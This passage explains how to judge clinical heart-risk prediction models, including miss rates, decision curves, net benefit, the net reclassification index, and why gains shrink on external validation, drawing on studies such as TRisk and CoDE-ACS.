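The model misses more events, yet the people it places below the threshold have a lower average risk. It places 1,000 more people there, and they account for only 20 more events, a rate of 2%. Adding them to a group with a rate of 3.3% lowers the average. The miss rate isn't diluted in this way because its denominator is always the same 1,000 events.

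A paper could truthfully report either that the model's low-risk group has a lower event rate or that the model misses 10% more events than the score. Readers can't tell which measure a claim is based on unless the paper names it and gives the counts. Many papers report the event rate below the threshold as the negative predictive value (one minus that rate), which here is 96.7% for the score and 96.9% for the model.

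The event rate below the threshold matters to a patient whose doctor has just called them low-risk, because it is the proportion of people given that prediction who go on to have an event. A health service that wants to know what proportion of heart attacks its prevention program will fail to reach needs the miss rate. When events are rare, the event rate alone can make a useless tool look good. If 1% of people will have an event, a tool that flags nobody has an event rate of 1% below the threshold, and so a negative predictive value of 99%, but misses every event.

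### Three ways to compare the same two tools

The table above compares the tools at the same threshold. Researchers can also lower the model's threshold until it finds as many events as the score or flags as many people. The last two rows of the next table are based on the assumptions that the model's risks are correct, that 210 people have a predicted risk between 9% and 10%, and that another 790 have one between 6% and 9%. About 20 people in the first group and 59 in the second would then have an event.

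| Comparison | Model's threshold | Flagged: score / model | Events found: score / model | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold | 10% | 4,000 / 3,000 | 800 / 780 | What changes if doctors switch tools and keep their rule? |
| Same sensitivity | 9% | 4,000 / 3,210 | 800 / 800 | How many people could avoid treatment without any more missed events? |
| Same number flagged | 6% | 4,000 / 4,000 | 800 / 859 | How many more events would the same number of treatments reach? |

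For a decision about statins, the first comparison matters most, because the threshold reflects how doctors and patients weigh a needless treatment against a missed event. Switching to the model spares 980 people an unnecessary statin and misses 20 more events, or 49 people spared for each extra miss. Anyone who accepts the 10% threshold is willing to treat nine people needlessly to treat one who needs it, so they should prefer the model. Net benefit expresses this trade-off as a single number.

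The first comparison, at the same risk threshold, is reliable only if both tools are well calibrated. A score that predicts twice everyone's true risk will catch nearly all the events at a 10% threshold, which makes an accurate model look insensitive beside it. The other two comparisons depend only on how the tools rank patients, so a uniform error doesn't affect them. However, they may match the tools at a threshold that no doctor would choose.

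### TRisk: a third fewer people to treat?

Rao and colleagues compared QRISK3 with their own model, TRisk, a transformer that reads a patient's medical history as a sequence of codes. The codes cover 3,858 diagnoses, 390 categories of medicine, 1,439 laboratory tests and 679 procedures, and each is tagged with the patient's age at the time. The model's inputs don't include the patient's sex or how deprived their area is.

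The data came from about 3 million adults aged 25 to 84 in England between 1998 and 2015, none of whom had cardiovascular disease or took a statin at the start. In the journal version, which Rao and colleagues published in June 2025, 291 general practices supplied the development data and 98 the validation data. TRisk had a C-index of 0.910, against 0.831 for QRISK3. The preprint gives these results per 1,000 people:

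| Tool and threshold | Flagged | Events found | Events missed | Event rate below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRISK3, 10% | 272 | 36 | 9 | 1.2% |
| TRisk, 10% | 216 | 39 | 5 | 0.6% |
| TRisk, 15% | 178 | 37 | 8 | 1.0% |
| TRisk, 20% | 152 | 35 | 10 | 1.2% |

With both thresholds at 10%, TRisk flagged 21% fewer people than QRISK3 and missed fewer events. The larger claim, that TRisk could cut the number of people eligible for treatment by about a third while preventing at least as many events, depends on raising its threshold to 15%. At that threshold, it flagged 35% fewer people than QRISK3 did at 10% and missed about the same number of events.

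This comparison holds sensitivity roughly constant, so it shows how much more efficient TRisk is, but it doesn't justify a 15% threshold. If a statin is worth taking at a risk of 10%, it is worth taking at 12%, whichever tool estimated the risk. For GPs who keep NICE's 10% threshold, the relevant reduction is 21%. Rao and colleagues themselves write that where treatment is cheap and safe, doctors could treat more people and TRisk would still select them better.

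The claim that events would be "prevented" is also an inference, because the study only counted the people each tool would have flagged. That inference depends on the drugs working equally well in the people TRisk flags.

The table also undercounts events. Half the patients had less than 2.5 years of follow-up, and the table counts anyone without a recorded event as healthy, even if they left early. The 45 events per 1,000 are therefore well short of a ten-year total. Only about 2 of the 38 people (5%) whom TRisk placed between 10% and 15% had a recorded event, which is one sign of the undercount. The undercount may not affect both tools equally. A model that uses every recent test and prescription could be especially good at predicting events in the next year or two, for example when a GP has already started investigating a patient's chest pain. However, TRisk also did better in the net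 benefit analysis, which the researchers corrected for censoring.

QRISK3 probably did worse in this test than it would in a GP surgery. Total cholesterol was missing for 73% of patients, body mass index for 59% and blood pressure for 39%, and the researchers filled the gaps with estimates. A GP would measure these at a health check. TRisk needs no such estimates, which is an advantage when scanning the records of people who haven't come in for a check. The extra information TRisk uses seems to explain most of its lead, since DeepSurv, a neural network limited to QRISK3's inputs, reached only 0.846.

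The gain was smaller in patients with diabetes. Per 1,000 patients in the validation practices, QRISK3 at 10% flagged 866 and missed 3 of 117 events, while TRisk flagged 757 and missed 2. Treating everyone with diabetes, as many guidelines have recommended, would miss no events.

The validation practices supplied no development data, but they came from the same English database as the development practices, the Clinical Practice Research Datalink. The researchers allocated practices at random, so the two groups covered the same years and had the same kind of records. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues built QRISK3 on a different database, QResearch, so only TRisk was tested on the database used to develop it. Rao and colleagues call for tests on other British and foreign records, and until someone runs them, the size of the gain elsewhere is unknown.

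### Chest pain: how many missed events do doctors accept?

The threshold is much lower in emergency care than in general practice. An emergency doctor who sends home a patient having a heart attack may not get another chance to treat them, and keeping the patient for a second blood test takes a few hours, whereas a GP who misses a patient with a predicted risk of 9% can recalculate it in a few years.

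In the chest pain literature, the "acceptable miss rate" usually means the share of discharged patients who go on to have an event, which is the event rate below the threshold. Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues (2021), in *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home*, asked 509 clinicians at a 2018 conference what 30-day risk of a major adverse cardiac event they would accept. Of these, 47% chose 0.1% or 0.01%, and only 29% chose 1% to 2%. Later in 2018, the American College of Emergency Physicians published a policy that 1% to 2% is acceptable. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, repeated the survey in 2021 and got almost the same answers, with half choosing 0.1% or less and 31% choosing 1% to 2%. However, only 126 of more than 2,000 online attendees took part, and the word "missed"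 may have pushed answers down because it suggests a mistake. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* reports a similar preference among Dutch GPs, who would aim for 0.1% to 1.0%.

These answers probably reflect fear of lawsuits as well as concern for patients, since a missed heart attack leads to more malpractice claims in the United States than any other condition. In *The Association between Medicolegal and Professional Concerns and Chest Pain Admission Rates* (2015), physicians said they would not have admitted 29% of their patients if a miss rate of 1% to 2% had been acceptable.

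Very low miss rates are hard to justify by the patient's own interests. Weinstock and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 164 people admitted to hospital suffers preventable harm that contributes to their death. That figure covers all inpatients, most of them sicker than someone with low-risk chest pain. But even if the danger were a tenth as large, admitting 10,000 people to avoid one event after discharge would contribute to about six deaths. According to *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm*, an analysis by Kline and colleagues supported accepting a rate of 2% once the harm of further testing is included.

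Clinicians also seem to tolerate more missed events in practice than they say they would in surveys. In a South Australian trial reported by the European Society of Cardiology (2024), 48 of the 4,350 patients (1.1%) sent home from the emergency department at usual-care hospitals died or had a heart attack within 30 days. Some of those deaths would have been unrelated to the heart.

### The HEART score

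Patients with a HEART score of three or less have an event rate close to ACEP's limit. *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score* describes a meta-analysis that found an event rate of 1.6% in this group, with a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 47.0% for the threshold. Across studies, event rates ranged from 0.9% to 5.9% and sensitivities from 75.5% to 100%.

Event rates depend heavily on what researchers count as an event. Weinstock and colleagues compare a Dutch study, which found a rate of 1.7%, with an American one, which found 0.4%. The Dutch researchers used one troponin test and counted planned procedures to open arteries over six weeks. The American researchers used two tests and counted only deaths and heart attacks over 30 days. According to Samuels and colleagues, 58% of the events in the Dutch study were procedures. In *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score*,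 the event rate among the 926 patients whom doctors discharged on their own judgement was 2.2%, or 0.5% without planned procedures. Doctors who say they accept a rate of 0.1% may therefore be counting different events from researchers who report 1.7%.

### Machine-learning models that use troponin

*Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations* (Doudesis, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDE-ACS, a boosted-tree model that combines a patient's troponin level with 12 other facts, such as age, ECG changes and hours since the symptoms began. It gives a score from 0 to 100 for the probability that the patient is having a heart attack. A score below 3 rules one out, and a score of 61 or more counts as high probability. The researchers trained the model on 10,038 patients in Scotland and tested it on 10,286 patients from seven studies elsewhere,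 of whom 1,299 had a heart attack.

After one blood test, CoDE-ACS ruled out a heart attack in 61% of the test patients. The usual fixed rule, a troponin level below 5 nanograms per liter in patients with no worrying ECG and more than three hours of symptoms, ruled it out in 27%. Of the patients ruled out, 0.4% had a heart attack under CoDE-ACS and 0.3% under the fixed rule. Because CoDE-ACS ruled out more than twice as many people, these similar rates mean it missed about 27 heart attacks, while the fixed rule missed about 8. The paper also reports a sensitivity of 98.3% for the fixed rule, which would mean 22 misses. The 0.3% and 98.3% figures can't both describe the same patients, so the number of extra misses with CoDE-ACS is uncertain.

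CoDE-ACS's own sensitivity of 97.9% also needs careful reading, because in 1,032 of the 1,299 heart attacks the first troponin result was already above the diagnostic limit, and doctors would not have sent those patients home. The other 267 patients had a normal first result and were harder to identify. If all 27 missed heart attacks were in this group, the sensitivity for the group was about 90%. This matches the Scottish data, where a threshold of 3 found 90.2% of the heart attacks in patients with a normal first result, although only 0.5% of those scoring below the threshold had a heart attack. Doudesis and colleagues had set targets for this group in advance, a sensitivity of 90% and a negative predictive value of 99.5%, based partly on an international survey of the risk physicians accept.

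The event rate among patients below a threshold is an average, and patients just under the threshold have a higher risk. Lowering the CoDE-ACS threshold from 3 to 2 reduces the share of patients ruled out from 61% to 50% and raises sensitivity to 98.8%. These figures imply that roughly 1,100 more patients would stay for further tests and about 11 of them would be found to have had a heart attack, a rate of 1%. Patients who score between 2 and 3 therefore have more than twice the 0.4% average risk of all patients below 3, and a hospital that wants to keep every patient's risk under 1% would have to use the lower threshold.

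Guideline pathways that use a second blood test are a stronger comparator than the fixed rule. In 5,634 patients, Doudesis and colleagues compared CoDE-ACS with the European Society of Cardiology's 0/1-hour pathway, which measures troponin on arrival and an hour later. On arrival, CoDE-ACS ruled out 57% of patients and the pathway 27%, with event rates of 0.3% and 0.1%. After the second test, CoDE-ACS left 14% of patients without a clear answer and the pathway 29%. In a comparison of 2,271 patients, CoDE-ACS ruled out 66% and a HEART-based pathway with a second test at three hours ruled out 16%. CoDE-ACS works only with one manufacturer's troponin test, and no doctor used it to treat the patients in these studies.

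A newer model had a smaller lead after the second blood test. *Machine learning for diagnosing non-ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction* (Champetier, Lopez-Ayala and colleagues, 2026) presents FAST-NSTEMI, which needs fewer inputs and which anyone can use and check. The researchers chose thresholds on their development patients, aiming for a sensitivity of 99%, and then tested the model at a hospital in Heidelberg. After one blood test, it ruled a heart attack in or out for 32.1% of patients, against 14.9% for the 0/1-hour pathway. After two, the figures were 77.1% and 72.8%. Most of the benefit would therefore be an earlier answer for some patients. The researchers warn that tuning the thresholds for their own model may favor it.

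### How many events the figure rests on

The precision of a sensitivity depends on the number of events, however many patients the study has. If a model finds 59 of 65 events, its sensitivity is 91%. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion, gives

(*p* + z²/2*n* ± z√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + z²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + z²/*n*)

where *p* is 59/65, *n* is 65 and z is 1.96. The 95% interval runs from about 81% to 96%, so the model may miss anything from one event in 25 to almost one in five. A rival that found 62 of the 65 would have a sensitivity of 95%, but a difference of three patients is weak evidence that it is better.

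The event rate below the threshold can look precise even when the same study's sensitivity is uncertain, because it is calculated from many more people. In *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score*, GPs urgently referred 26 of the 32 patients with chest pain who went on to have an event, a sensitivity of 81.3% (interval 63.6% to 92.8%). The negative predictive value was 98.8% (interval 97.6% to 99.4%). The GPs might have missed a third of the events, which is not apparent from the negative predictive value alone.

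Published intervals can be too narrow. In an American group of 1,571 patients, CoDE-ACS found 63 of 64 heart attacks, and Doudesis and colleagues give the sensitivity as 98.4%, with an interval from 97.7% to 98.9%. That interval would fit 1,571 heart attacks, but for 64, Wilson's method gives 92% to 99.7%. A small study can also miss no heart attacks by chance. In *First-line risk stratification with machine learning models facilitates rapid triage*, a model combined with the 0/1-hour pathway ruled out 194 patients on arrival, and none had a heart attack. The true heart attack rate among such patients could still be nearly 2%, the top of ACEP's range.

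*The Evolution of Accelerated Diagnostic Protocols for Suspected Myocardial Infarction* reports a pooled sensitivity of 99.1% for the established 0/1-hour pathway, mostly from observational studies. The one randomized trial in the review found a sensitivity of 96.6%, with an interval from 88.3% to 99.6%.

To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 1% of heart attacks, a study would need to include about 300 heart attacks and the model would have to detect them all, because a model with a true miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of detecting all 300. In the CoDE-ACS validation, only 3% of patients with a normal first troponin result were having a heart attack, so a study of that group would need almost 10,000 patients.

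## Weighing missed events against unnecessary treatment

In the invented example of 10,000 people, 1,000 will have an event. The guideline score flags 4,000 people at a 10% threshold, including 800 who will have an event, while the model flags 3,000, including 780 who will. Switching to the model would mean 20 more missed events and 980 fewer unnecessary treatments. Net benefit uses the doctor's threshold to weigh the missed events against the unnecessary treatments.

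### From a threshold to net benefit

A doctor who treats patients whose risk is 10% or higher accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each needed one. This ratio gives a formula for weighing missed events against unnecessary treatment.

Let B again be the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have an event, and H the harm of treating someone who wouldn't. Treating everyone a tool flags then gains B × TP − H × FP, where TP is the number of true positives and FP the number of false positives. Dividing by B turns this into a number of needed treatments, and dividing by the number of patients, *n*, allows for the size of the study. Since the threshold *t* is H/(H + B), H/B equals *t*/(1 − *t*), and the result is

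net benefit = TP/*n* − FP/*n* × *t*/(1 − *t*)

At 10%, each false positive costs 0.1/0.9, or one ninth of a true positive.

| Strategy at 10% | True positives | False positives | True positives minus a ninth of false positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline score | 800 | 3,200 | 444 | 0.044 |
| Model | 780 | 2,220 | 533 | 0.053 |
| Treat everyone | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

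The model's net benefit is 0.009 higher than the guideline score's, although it misses 20 more events. This difference is equivalent to finding 89 more events among the 10,000 people without treating anyone else unnecessarily. It is also equivalent to sparing 800 people an unnecessary treatment without missing any more events. The model spares 980 people, but each missed event counts as much as nine unnecessary treatments, so the 20 extra misses offset 180 of them.

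Someone who considers a missed event as bad as 99 unnecessary treatments would reverse this ranking of the two sets of flags, with a net benefit of 0.077 for the score and 0.076 for the model. But that weighting implies treating from a risk of 1%, and at that threshold both tools would flag many more people. Treating everyone would give a net benefit of 0.091, higher than either tool with flags set at 10%. The two sets of flags are equally good when a missed event is as bad as 49 unnecessary treatments, which corresponds to a threshold of 2%.

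Net benefit can't exceed the event rate, so its values are hard to compare between groups of patients with different event rates. Van Calster and colleagues' example, an ovarian cancer model, has a net benefit of 0.44 at a 10% threshold, about eight times that of the heart model above. But 49% of the women in that study had cancer, and giving every woman the larger operation would have had a net benefit of 0.43.

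The size of a gain matters when the new model needs an extra test. Dividing 1 by the gain gives the test tradeoff, here 1/0.0089, or about 113. If the model needed a heart scan, doctors would have to scan about 113 people for each gain equivalent to finding one more event. They could then judge whether that is worth the cost and radiation.

### Reading a decision curve

Doctors and patients don't all use the same threshold, so researchers calculate net benefit at many thresholds and plot it against the threshold as a decision curve, a method that Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero at every threshold. The line for treating everyone starts at the event rate and falls as the threshold rises, crossing zero where the threshold equals the event rate. A model is worth using at a given threshold only if its curve is above both lines there.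 Treating everyone has the higher net benefit of the two at thresholds below the event rate, and treating nobody does at thresholds above it.

The plot matters only over the range of risk thresholds that patients and doctors might reasonably use. For statins, that range might run from 3%, where they become an option under American guidelines, to 20% for a patient who dislikes tablets. A model that does better only at thresholds above 40% has no advantage for this decision. Researchers should choose the range before they see the curves so that they can't pick the part where their model does best.

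The TRisk study compared a neural network with QRISK3 in English GP records. Its counts are enough to calculate three points on each curve, but the points are approximate because the study reported whole numbers of people per 1,000.

| Threshold | QRISK3 | TRisk | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.019 | −0.061 |
| 15% | 0.002 | 0.012 | −0.124 |
| 20% | −0.003 | 0.006 | −0.194 |

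TRisk is ahead throughout, but QRISK3's result at 20% looks alarming, because it suggests that treating nobody would be better than following the score. Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, explains such crossings by rewriting the formula as

net benefit = *s*/(1 − *t*) × (event rate among the flagged − *t*)

where *s* is the share of patients flagged. A tool beats treating nobody exactly when the event rate among the people it flags is higher than the threshold. QRISK3 flagged 131 people per 1,000 at 20%, and 24 of them (18%) had a recorded event. Follow-up in that study was short, though, so many of the other 107 may have had an event later, which probably explains the negative value. A proper analysis first estimates the event rate among the flagged people with a method that allows for censoring, as the TRisk researchers did for their own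 decision curves.

By the same algebra, a tool has a higher net benefit than treating everyone exactly when the event rate among people below the threshold is lower than the threshold itself. Both tools in the 10,000-person example easily meet this condition, with event rates of 3.3% for the score and 3.1% for the model. This rate alone can't rank two tools, because net benefit also depends on how many people each tool spares from treatment.

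At high thresholds, all the decision curves shrink towards zero and become hard to tell apart. Hoessly recommends plotting the positive predictive value at each threshold next to the decision curve. In data from the GUSTO-I trial of heart attack patients, a regression using age, blood pressure and other details stayed above both reference lines over a wider range of thresholds than one using only sex and the extent of ST elevation. The plot of positive predictive value made this difference easier to see.

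Statisticians disagree about whether a decision curve needs confidence intervals. Hoessly recommends them because the observed net benefit varies from sample to sample. Van Calster and colleagues ask for intervals on other measures but not on net benefit, though they note that this is debated. One argument for the exception is that a doctor must choose a strategy now and should take the one with the highest expected value, however uncertain that value is. This argument works for a choice between two tools that are already available, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a new one would want to know whether a lead of 0.009 in net benefit could be due to chance.

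### What wrong risks do to the curve

Net benefit depends on the predicted risks themselves, so miscalibration can lower it without changing the C-index. Suppose a fault doubled all the guideline score's predictions in the 10,000-person example. A doctor who treats from 20% would then treat the same 4,000 people whom the correct score flags at 10%. Only 20% of them have an event, so net benefit would be 800 − 3,200/4, which is zero, and with a slightly larger error the score would do harm. If the fault instead divided the predictions by four, a doctor who treats from 2.5% would treat those same 4,000 people and leave out 6,000 with an event rate of 3.3%. Net benefit would be 0.072, compared with 0.077 for treating everyone. Hoessly notes that overestimation tends to do harm at thresholds above the event rate, and underestimation at thresholds below it.

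A calibration error leads to worse treatment decisions only when it puts people on the wrong side of the treatment threshold. If a model predicts a risk of 80% for people whose true risk is 90%, and 20% for people whose true risk is 10%, all its predictions are wrong, but at any threshold it does no worse than treating everyone or nobody.

A good overall result can also hide harm to particular groups. Hoessly gives an example with 50 men and 50 women and a treatment threshold of 50% risk. The predictions are correct on average at each level of risk, and the model beats both treating everyone and treating no one. But the ten men it flags have a true risk of 40%, so men would be better off if doctors treated no men. The ten women it doesn't flag have a true risk of 60%, so women would be better off if doctors treated all women. Separate decision curves for men and women would reveal this.

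Researchers can estimate how much net benefit a model loses through poor calibration. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) suggests trying every possible cut-off on the model's predictions at each threshold and plotting the highest net benefit found. The gap between this upper curve and the ordinary one is the net benefit that recalibration could add. In the paper's simulated data, where 20% of people had the event, the gap was large between thresholds of 10% and 60%. Drawing the upper curve for both a guideline score and a new model would show whether the model still does better when both are calibrated as well as possible. The upper curve is somewhat optimistic because the cut-offs are chosen and evaluated on the same patients.

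The idea comes from cost curves, which computer scientists use for the same purpose. A cost curve plots the combined cost of missed events and false alarms, so lower is better. Millard and colleagues show that one version, the Brier curve, contains the same information as a decision curve:

net benefit = event rate − loss/(2 × (1 − *t*))

In the example, the loss at 10% is 0.100 for the guideline score and 0.084 for the model. These losses give the same values as before, 0.044 and 0.053. At any single threshold, the same tool ranks higher under both methods.

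Decision curves and Brier curves can disagree when researchers average over several thresholds. The Brier score is the area under the Brier curve, so it covers every threshold from 0 to 1, including those no doctor would use. An average of net benefit assumes that finding a future event is worth the same at every threshold. Millard and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if, for example, doctors offer lifestyle advice at a low risk and add a statin at a higher one, because the combination prevents more events. If two decision curves cross within the relevant range, reporting which tool is better at which thresholds is safer than averaging.

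### The net reclassification index

Many cardiology papers summarize the same trade-off with the net reclassification index (NRI), which Michael Pencina and colleagues proposed in 2008. Researchers had found that adding promising new markers of heart disease to the Framingham score barely raised the AUROC. The NRI counts how many patients move between risk categories, which seemed closer to what doctors do because the categories determine treatment. In *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments*, Kerr, Wang and colleagues (2013) counted about 800 papers that used the index within five years, and it was especially popular in cardiovascular research.

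The index rewards a new model for moving people with events to a higher category and people without events to a lower one:

NRI = (share of events moving up − share moving down) + (share of non-events moving down − share moving up)

In the 10,000-person example, the first bracket is −20/1,000, or −0.020, and the second is 980/9,000, or 0.109, so the NRI is 0.089. The NRI can be as high as 2, so it isn't a proportion, although papers often describe it as the proportion of patients whose classification improved.

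With a single threshold, the NRI is the change in sensitivity plus the change in specificity, which is the change in the Youden index. It therefore shares that index's fault of weighting sensitivity and specificity equally, which is right only if the threshold equals the event rate. In this example the threshold does equal the event rate, so the NRI is the gain in net benefit divided by the event rate.

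When the event rate differs from the treatment threshold, the net reclassification improvement (NRI) can be positive for a model that makes treatment decisions worse. Suppose 300 of 10,000 people will have an event and doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%. A faulty new model wrongly moves 1,000 people with a true risk of 5% above the threshold. Doctors would then treat 50 more of the 300 people who will have an event (16.7%) and 950 more of the 9,700 who won't (9.8%), so the NRI is +0.07. Net benefit falls by 0.006, because a 10% threshold implies an exchange rate of nine unnecessary treatments for each needed one, and 50 needed treatments therefore justify at most 450 unnecessary ones.

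Kerr and colleagues use data on 5,878 Americans, 209 of whom had a coronary event, to show how much the overall NRI can obscure. Adding a coronary calcium score, a CT measure of hardened plaque in the heart's arteries, to the Framingham risk factors and race gave an NRI of 0.164 at a five-year risk threshold of 10%. This was the sum of 0.191 for people with events and −0.027 for people without. Because only 3.6% of participants had an event, adding the score introduced more classification errors than it corrected.

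The scan may still have been worthwhile. Per 1,000 people, those figures mean about 7 more events found and 26 more people flagged unnecessarily, or just under four unnecessary flags for each extra event found. A doctor who treats patients from a predicted risk of 10% would accept up to nine. At that threshold, net benefit rises by 0.004, before counting the cost and radiation of the scans. Readers can't tell from the NRI of 0.164 how many extra false alarms there were or whether they are acceptable.

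Another version of the index has no categories and counts every rise or fall in predicted risk equally, however small. In the calcium data, more than half the people without an event had a new risk within one percentage point of the old one. Kerr and colleagues also constructed cases in which the same new marker gave an NRI of 0.622 whether the original model was useless (AUROC 0.5) or nearly perfect (0.99). Pepe, Fan and colleagues (2015) found in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)* that the index is likely to be positive even for a marker with no predictive information, and even in a large, independent test set.

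Defenders of the net reclassification improvement (NRI), including Pencina, replied that it was never meant for badly calibrated models. Leening, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) make this argument in *Net reclassification improvement and integrated discrimination improvement require calibrated models*. As Enserro and Miller (2025) summarize it in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, the standard way of fitting a regression already makes the average predicted risk correct, so a critic's example built on a miscalibrated model doesn't apply. Researchers should check calibration before judging the marker.

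That reply is fair for a study that adds a marker to a regression and tests it in the same patients. It helps much less when researchers take a finished model to another hospital, where its average predicted risk is often wrong. It also does not address the equal weighting, which distorts the result even when every risk is correct. Leening and Pencina (2018), in *Absolute vs additive net reclassification index*, in effect concede this point. They recommend measures with suitable weights, such as net benefit or a weighted NRI, and reserve the NRI with the threshold set at the event rate for cases with no meaningful threshold. Kerr and colleagues show that the weighted NRI is equivalent to the change in net benefit. Steyerberg and Van Calster, who co-wrote the 2014 defence, have since signed the guidance that calls the NRI an invalid measure.

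Readers can still calculate the change in net benefit from a paper that reports only an NRI, as in the calcium example, if the paper gives the event and non-event components separately, along with the threshold and the event rate.

### Training a model for net benefit

Training normally rewards a model for accurate risks across the whole range, but a doctor with a 10% threshold only needs to know which patients are above it. A model with limited flexibility might do better if it concentrated on risks near the threshold. Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*. Net benefit changes only when a prediction crosses the threshold, so small adjustments to a model usually have no effect on net benefit and give the training algorithm no information about how to improve it. They replaced the sudden jump at the threshold with a smooth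 slope, started from a normally trained model, and made the slope steeper as training went on.

The first test used the records of 3,781 people from the Framingham study, 630 of whom developed coronary heart disease within 15 years. Around a 10% threshold, the standard regression had a net benefit of 0.097, compared with 0.095 for the regression trained for net benefit. For XGBoost, standard training gave 0.095 and training for net benefit gave about 0.094. Training for net benefit gave no clear improvement at 5% or 20% either. The standard regression did at least as well as XGBoost at all three thresholds, so XGBoost's flexibility didn't help in these data.

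Across 44 other datasets, the new training raised the average net benefit of regressions from 0.567 to 0.577 as a share of the maximum. The 95% interval for the gain ran from just below zero to 0.019, and the gain disappeared with smaller training sets. The new training didn't help XGBoost, which still had a higher net benefit, at about 0.67. Regressions gained most on the datasets where XGBoost had the largest lead over them, which suggests that the method partly makes up for a model that is too simple.

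*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) reports better results with a points score whose whole-number points were chosen to maximize net benefit over several thresholds. The score did as well as or better than ordinary regression, decision trees and other points scores on eight public datasets and a large set of credit records. Points scores are among the least flexible models, so the two papers may not conflict. The method could be worth trying for a bedside score like TIMI, but there is little reason to expect it to fix a complex model.

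### What net benefit leaves out

Net benefit gives every true positive the same value, so it assumes that treatment works equally well for everyone the tool flags. Suppose preventing a heart attack is worth 40 times the trouble of taking a statin for ten years. If the drug prevents 25% of events, a person with risk *p* gains from it when *p* × 0.25 × 40 is more than 1, so the treatment threshold is 10%. The threshold falls to 6.25% if the drug prevents 40% of events and rises to 25% if it prevents 10%. Two people with the same 12% risk could therefore need different decisions, but a decision curve would treat them as identical.

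This matters most when a new model flags different people than the guideline score does. A model trained on hospital records might find patients whose risk comes from kidney failure or frailty, and a statin may help them less than it helps people whose risk comes from high cholesterol. The model's net benefit would then look good in the records but overstate what patients gained. Researchers can check for this by comparing the patients who move across the treatment threshold with the people in the drug's trials.

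Net benefit is also a calculation from past records, and no patient was treated differently because of it. If all 3,000 people the model flags took a statin that prevents a quarter of events, the statin would prevent about 195 of their 780 events. It would prevent fewer in practice, because some doctors would ignore the model's result and some patients would stop taking the tablets. The model's net benefit of 0.053 therefore doesn't mean that using it would prevent 533 events among 10,000 people. Only trials in which doctors use the model can measure how many events it prevents.

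### What an expert group says to report

The final version of Van Calster and colleagues' guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025. It reviews 32 measures and calls four measures and plots essential:

- the AUROC, for how well the model ranks patients;
- a calibration plot, for whether the predicted risks are correct;
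- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit with a decision curve;
- a plot of the predicted risks of people with and without the event, shown separately.

The last of these, which is the least familiar, shows how far the two groups overlap and how many patients have risks close to the threshold, where a small error can change the decision.

The group judged each measure on two criteria. The first was whether the measure is proper, meaning that a wrong model can't be expected to score better than the correct one. The second was whether it either describes the predictions alone or weighs the consequences of errors correctly. Seventeen measures meet both criteria. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and is common in machine-learning papers, meets neither.

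The ovarian cancer model underestimated risk in the validation data, where there were 23% more cancers than predicted. Recalibration improved every strictly proper measure but worsened most of the summary measures of classification. Someone who chose between the two versions by one of these summary measures could have kept the one that underestimated risk.

Sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values are optional in this scheme. For a heart model they are worth including as counts, because a hospital will want to know how many heart attacks the model would miss. The group also repeats an older rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 events, and notes that comparing the calibration of two models often takes more. Its advice is for yes-or-no outcomes, so researchers validating a ten-year risk score need versions of the same measures that allow for censoring.

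## Why a gain found in one cohort shrinks elsewhere

Most models perform best on the patients their developers used to build them. *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models* (Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues, 2022) reports 158 external validations of 104 published heart disease models, using patients from 17 clinical trials. The median C-index was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in the trials. A random ranking scores 0.5, so the typical model lost about half of its ability to rank patients.

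Part of this loss arose because trials admit a narrower range of patients than ordinary hospitals do, and similar patients are harder to rank by risk. Gulati and colleagues estimated this effect by calculating the C-index each model would have had in a trial if all its predicted risks had been correct. For models of patients with a heart attack or unstable angina, the median C-index fell from 0.76 to 0.70, and it would have fallen to 0.71 even if the predicted risks had been correct. Across all the models, about half the loss came from the narrower range of patients and half from wrong predictions.

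The predicted risks were typically off by about half the event rate. In 120 of 132 validations (91%), using the predictions gave a lower net benefit than treating everyone or treating nobody at some threshold between half and twice the event rate. When the threshold equaled the event rate, this happened in only 8% of validations.

Those models date from 1990 to 2015, but reviews of machine-learning models report losses too. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Major Cardiovascular Events*, pooled 28 studies of patients who had had a heart attack. The C-index of random forests was 0.87 in training data and 0.10 lower in validation data, and only six studies included an external validation. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of intensive-care models, found that the AUROC often fell by 0.05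 to 0.1 in external patients. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* found smaller falls than expected. But it also describes a sepsis prediction competition in which the AUROC dropped only slightly at a new hospital, while the score for timely warnings was worse than the score for making no predictions.

### Too few events

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training data as if they were real. This happens more easily when the data contain fewer events.

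Machine-learning models can be trained on very few events, as in the PERICARE study. In *External Validation of Clinical Risk Scores and Machine Learning Models*, Erdoğan, Yeşil and colleagues (2026) trained ten models at one Istanbul hospital to predict major adverse cardiovascular events within 30 days of non-cardiac surgery, then tested them at another. The study had 1,085 patients and 65 events, but the training hospital had only 27 of those events, among 707 patients.

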